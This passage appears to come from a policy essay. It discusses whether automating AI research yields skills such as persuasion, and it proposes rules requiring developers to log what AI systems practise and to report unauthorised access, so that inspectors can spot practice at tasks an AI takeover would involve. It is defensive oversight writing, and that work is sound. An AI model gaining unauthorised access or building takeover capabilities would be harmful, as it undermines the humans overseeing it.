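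*Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, defends the idea that technological progress could become very rapid once AI systems contribute to AI research. It responds to earlier critics rather than to Reed, who already accepts that companies may soon automate AI research. Refuting him would require showing that faster AI research also produces skill in fields where the researchers can't measure success.

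His argument does expose a gap in policies aimed only at internal use. If AI systems learn persuasion or politics mainly from customers, regulators need to know which results companies collect from those customers and which models they train on those results. A rule could require developers to record what each system has practised in simulators, internal projects and on the job, and to report quickly when a system gains unauthorised access. Inspectors could check these records for practice at tasks a takeover would involve, including tasks that would seem harmless in any single job.
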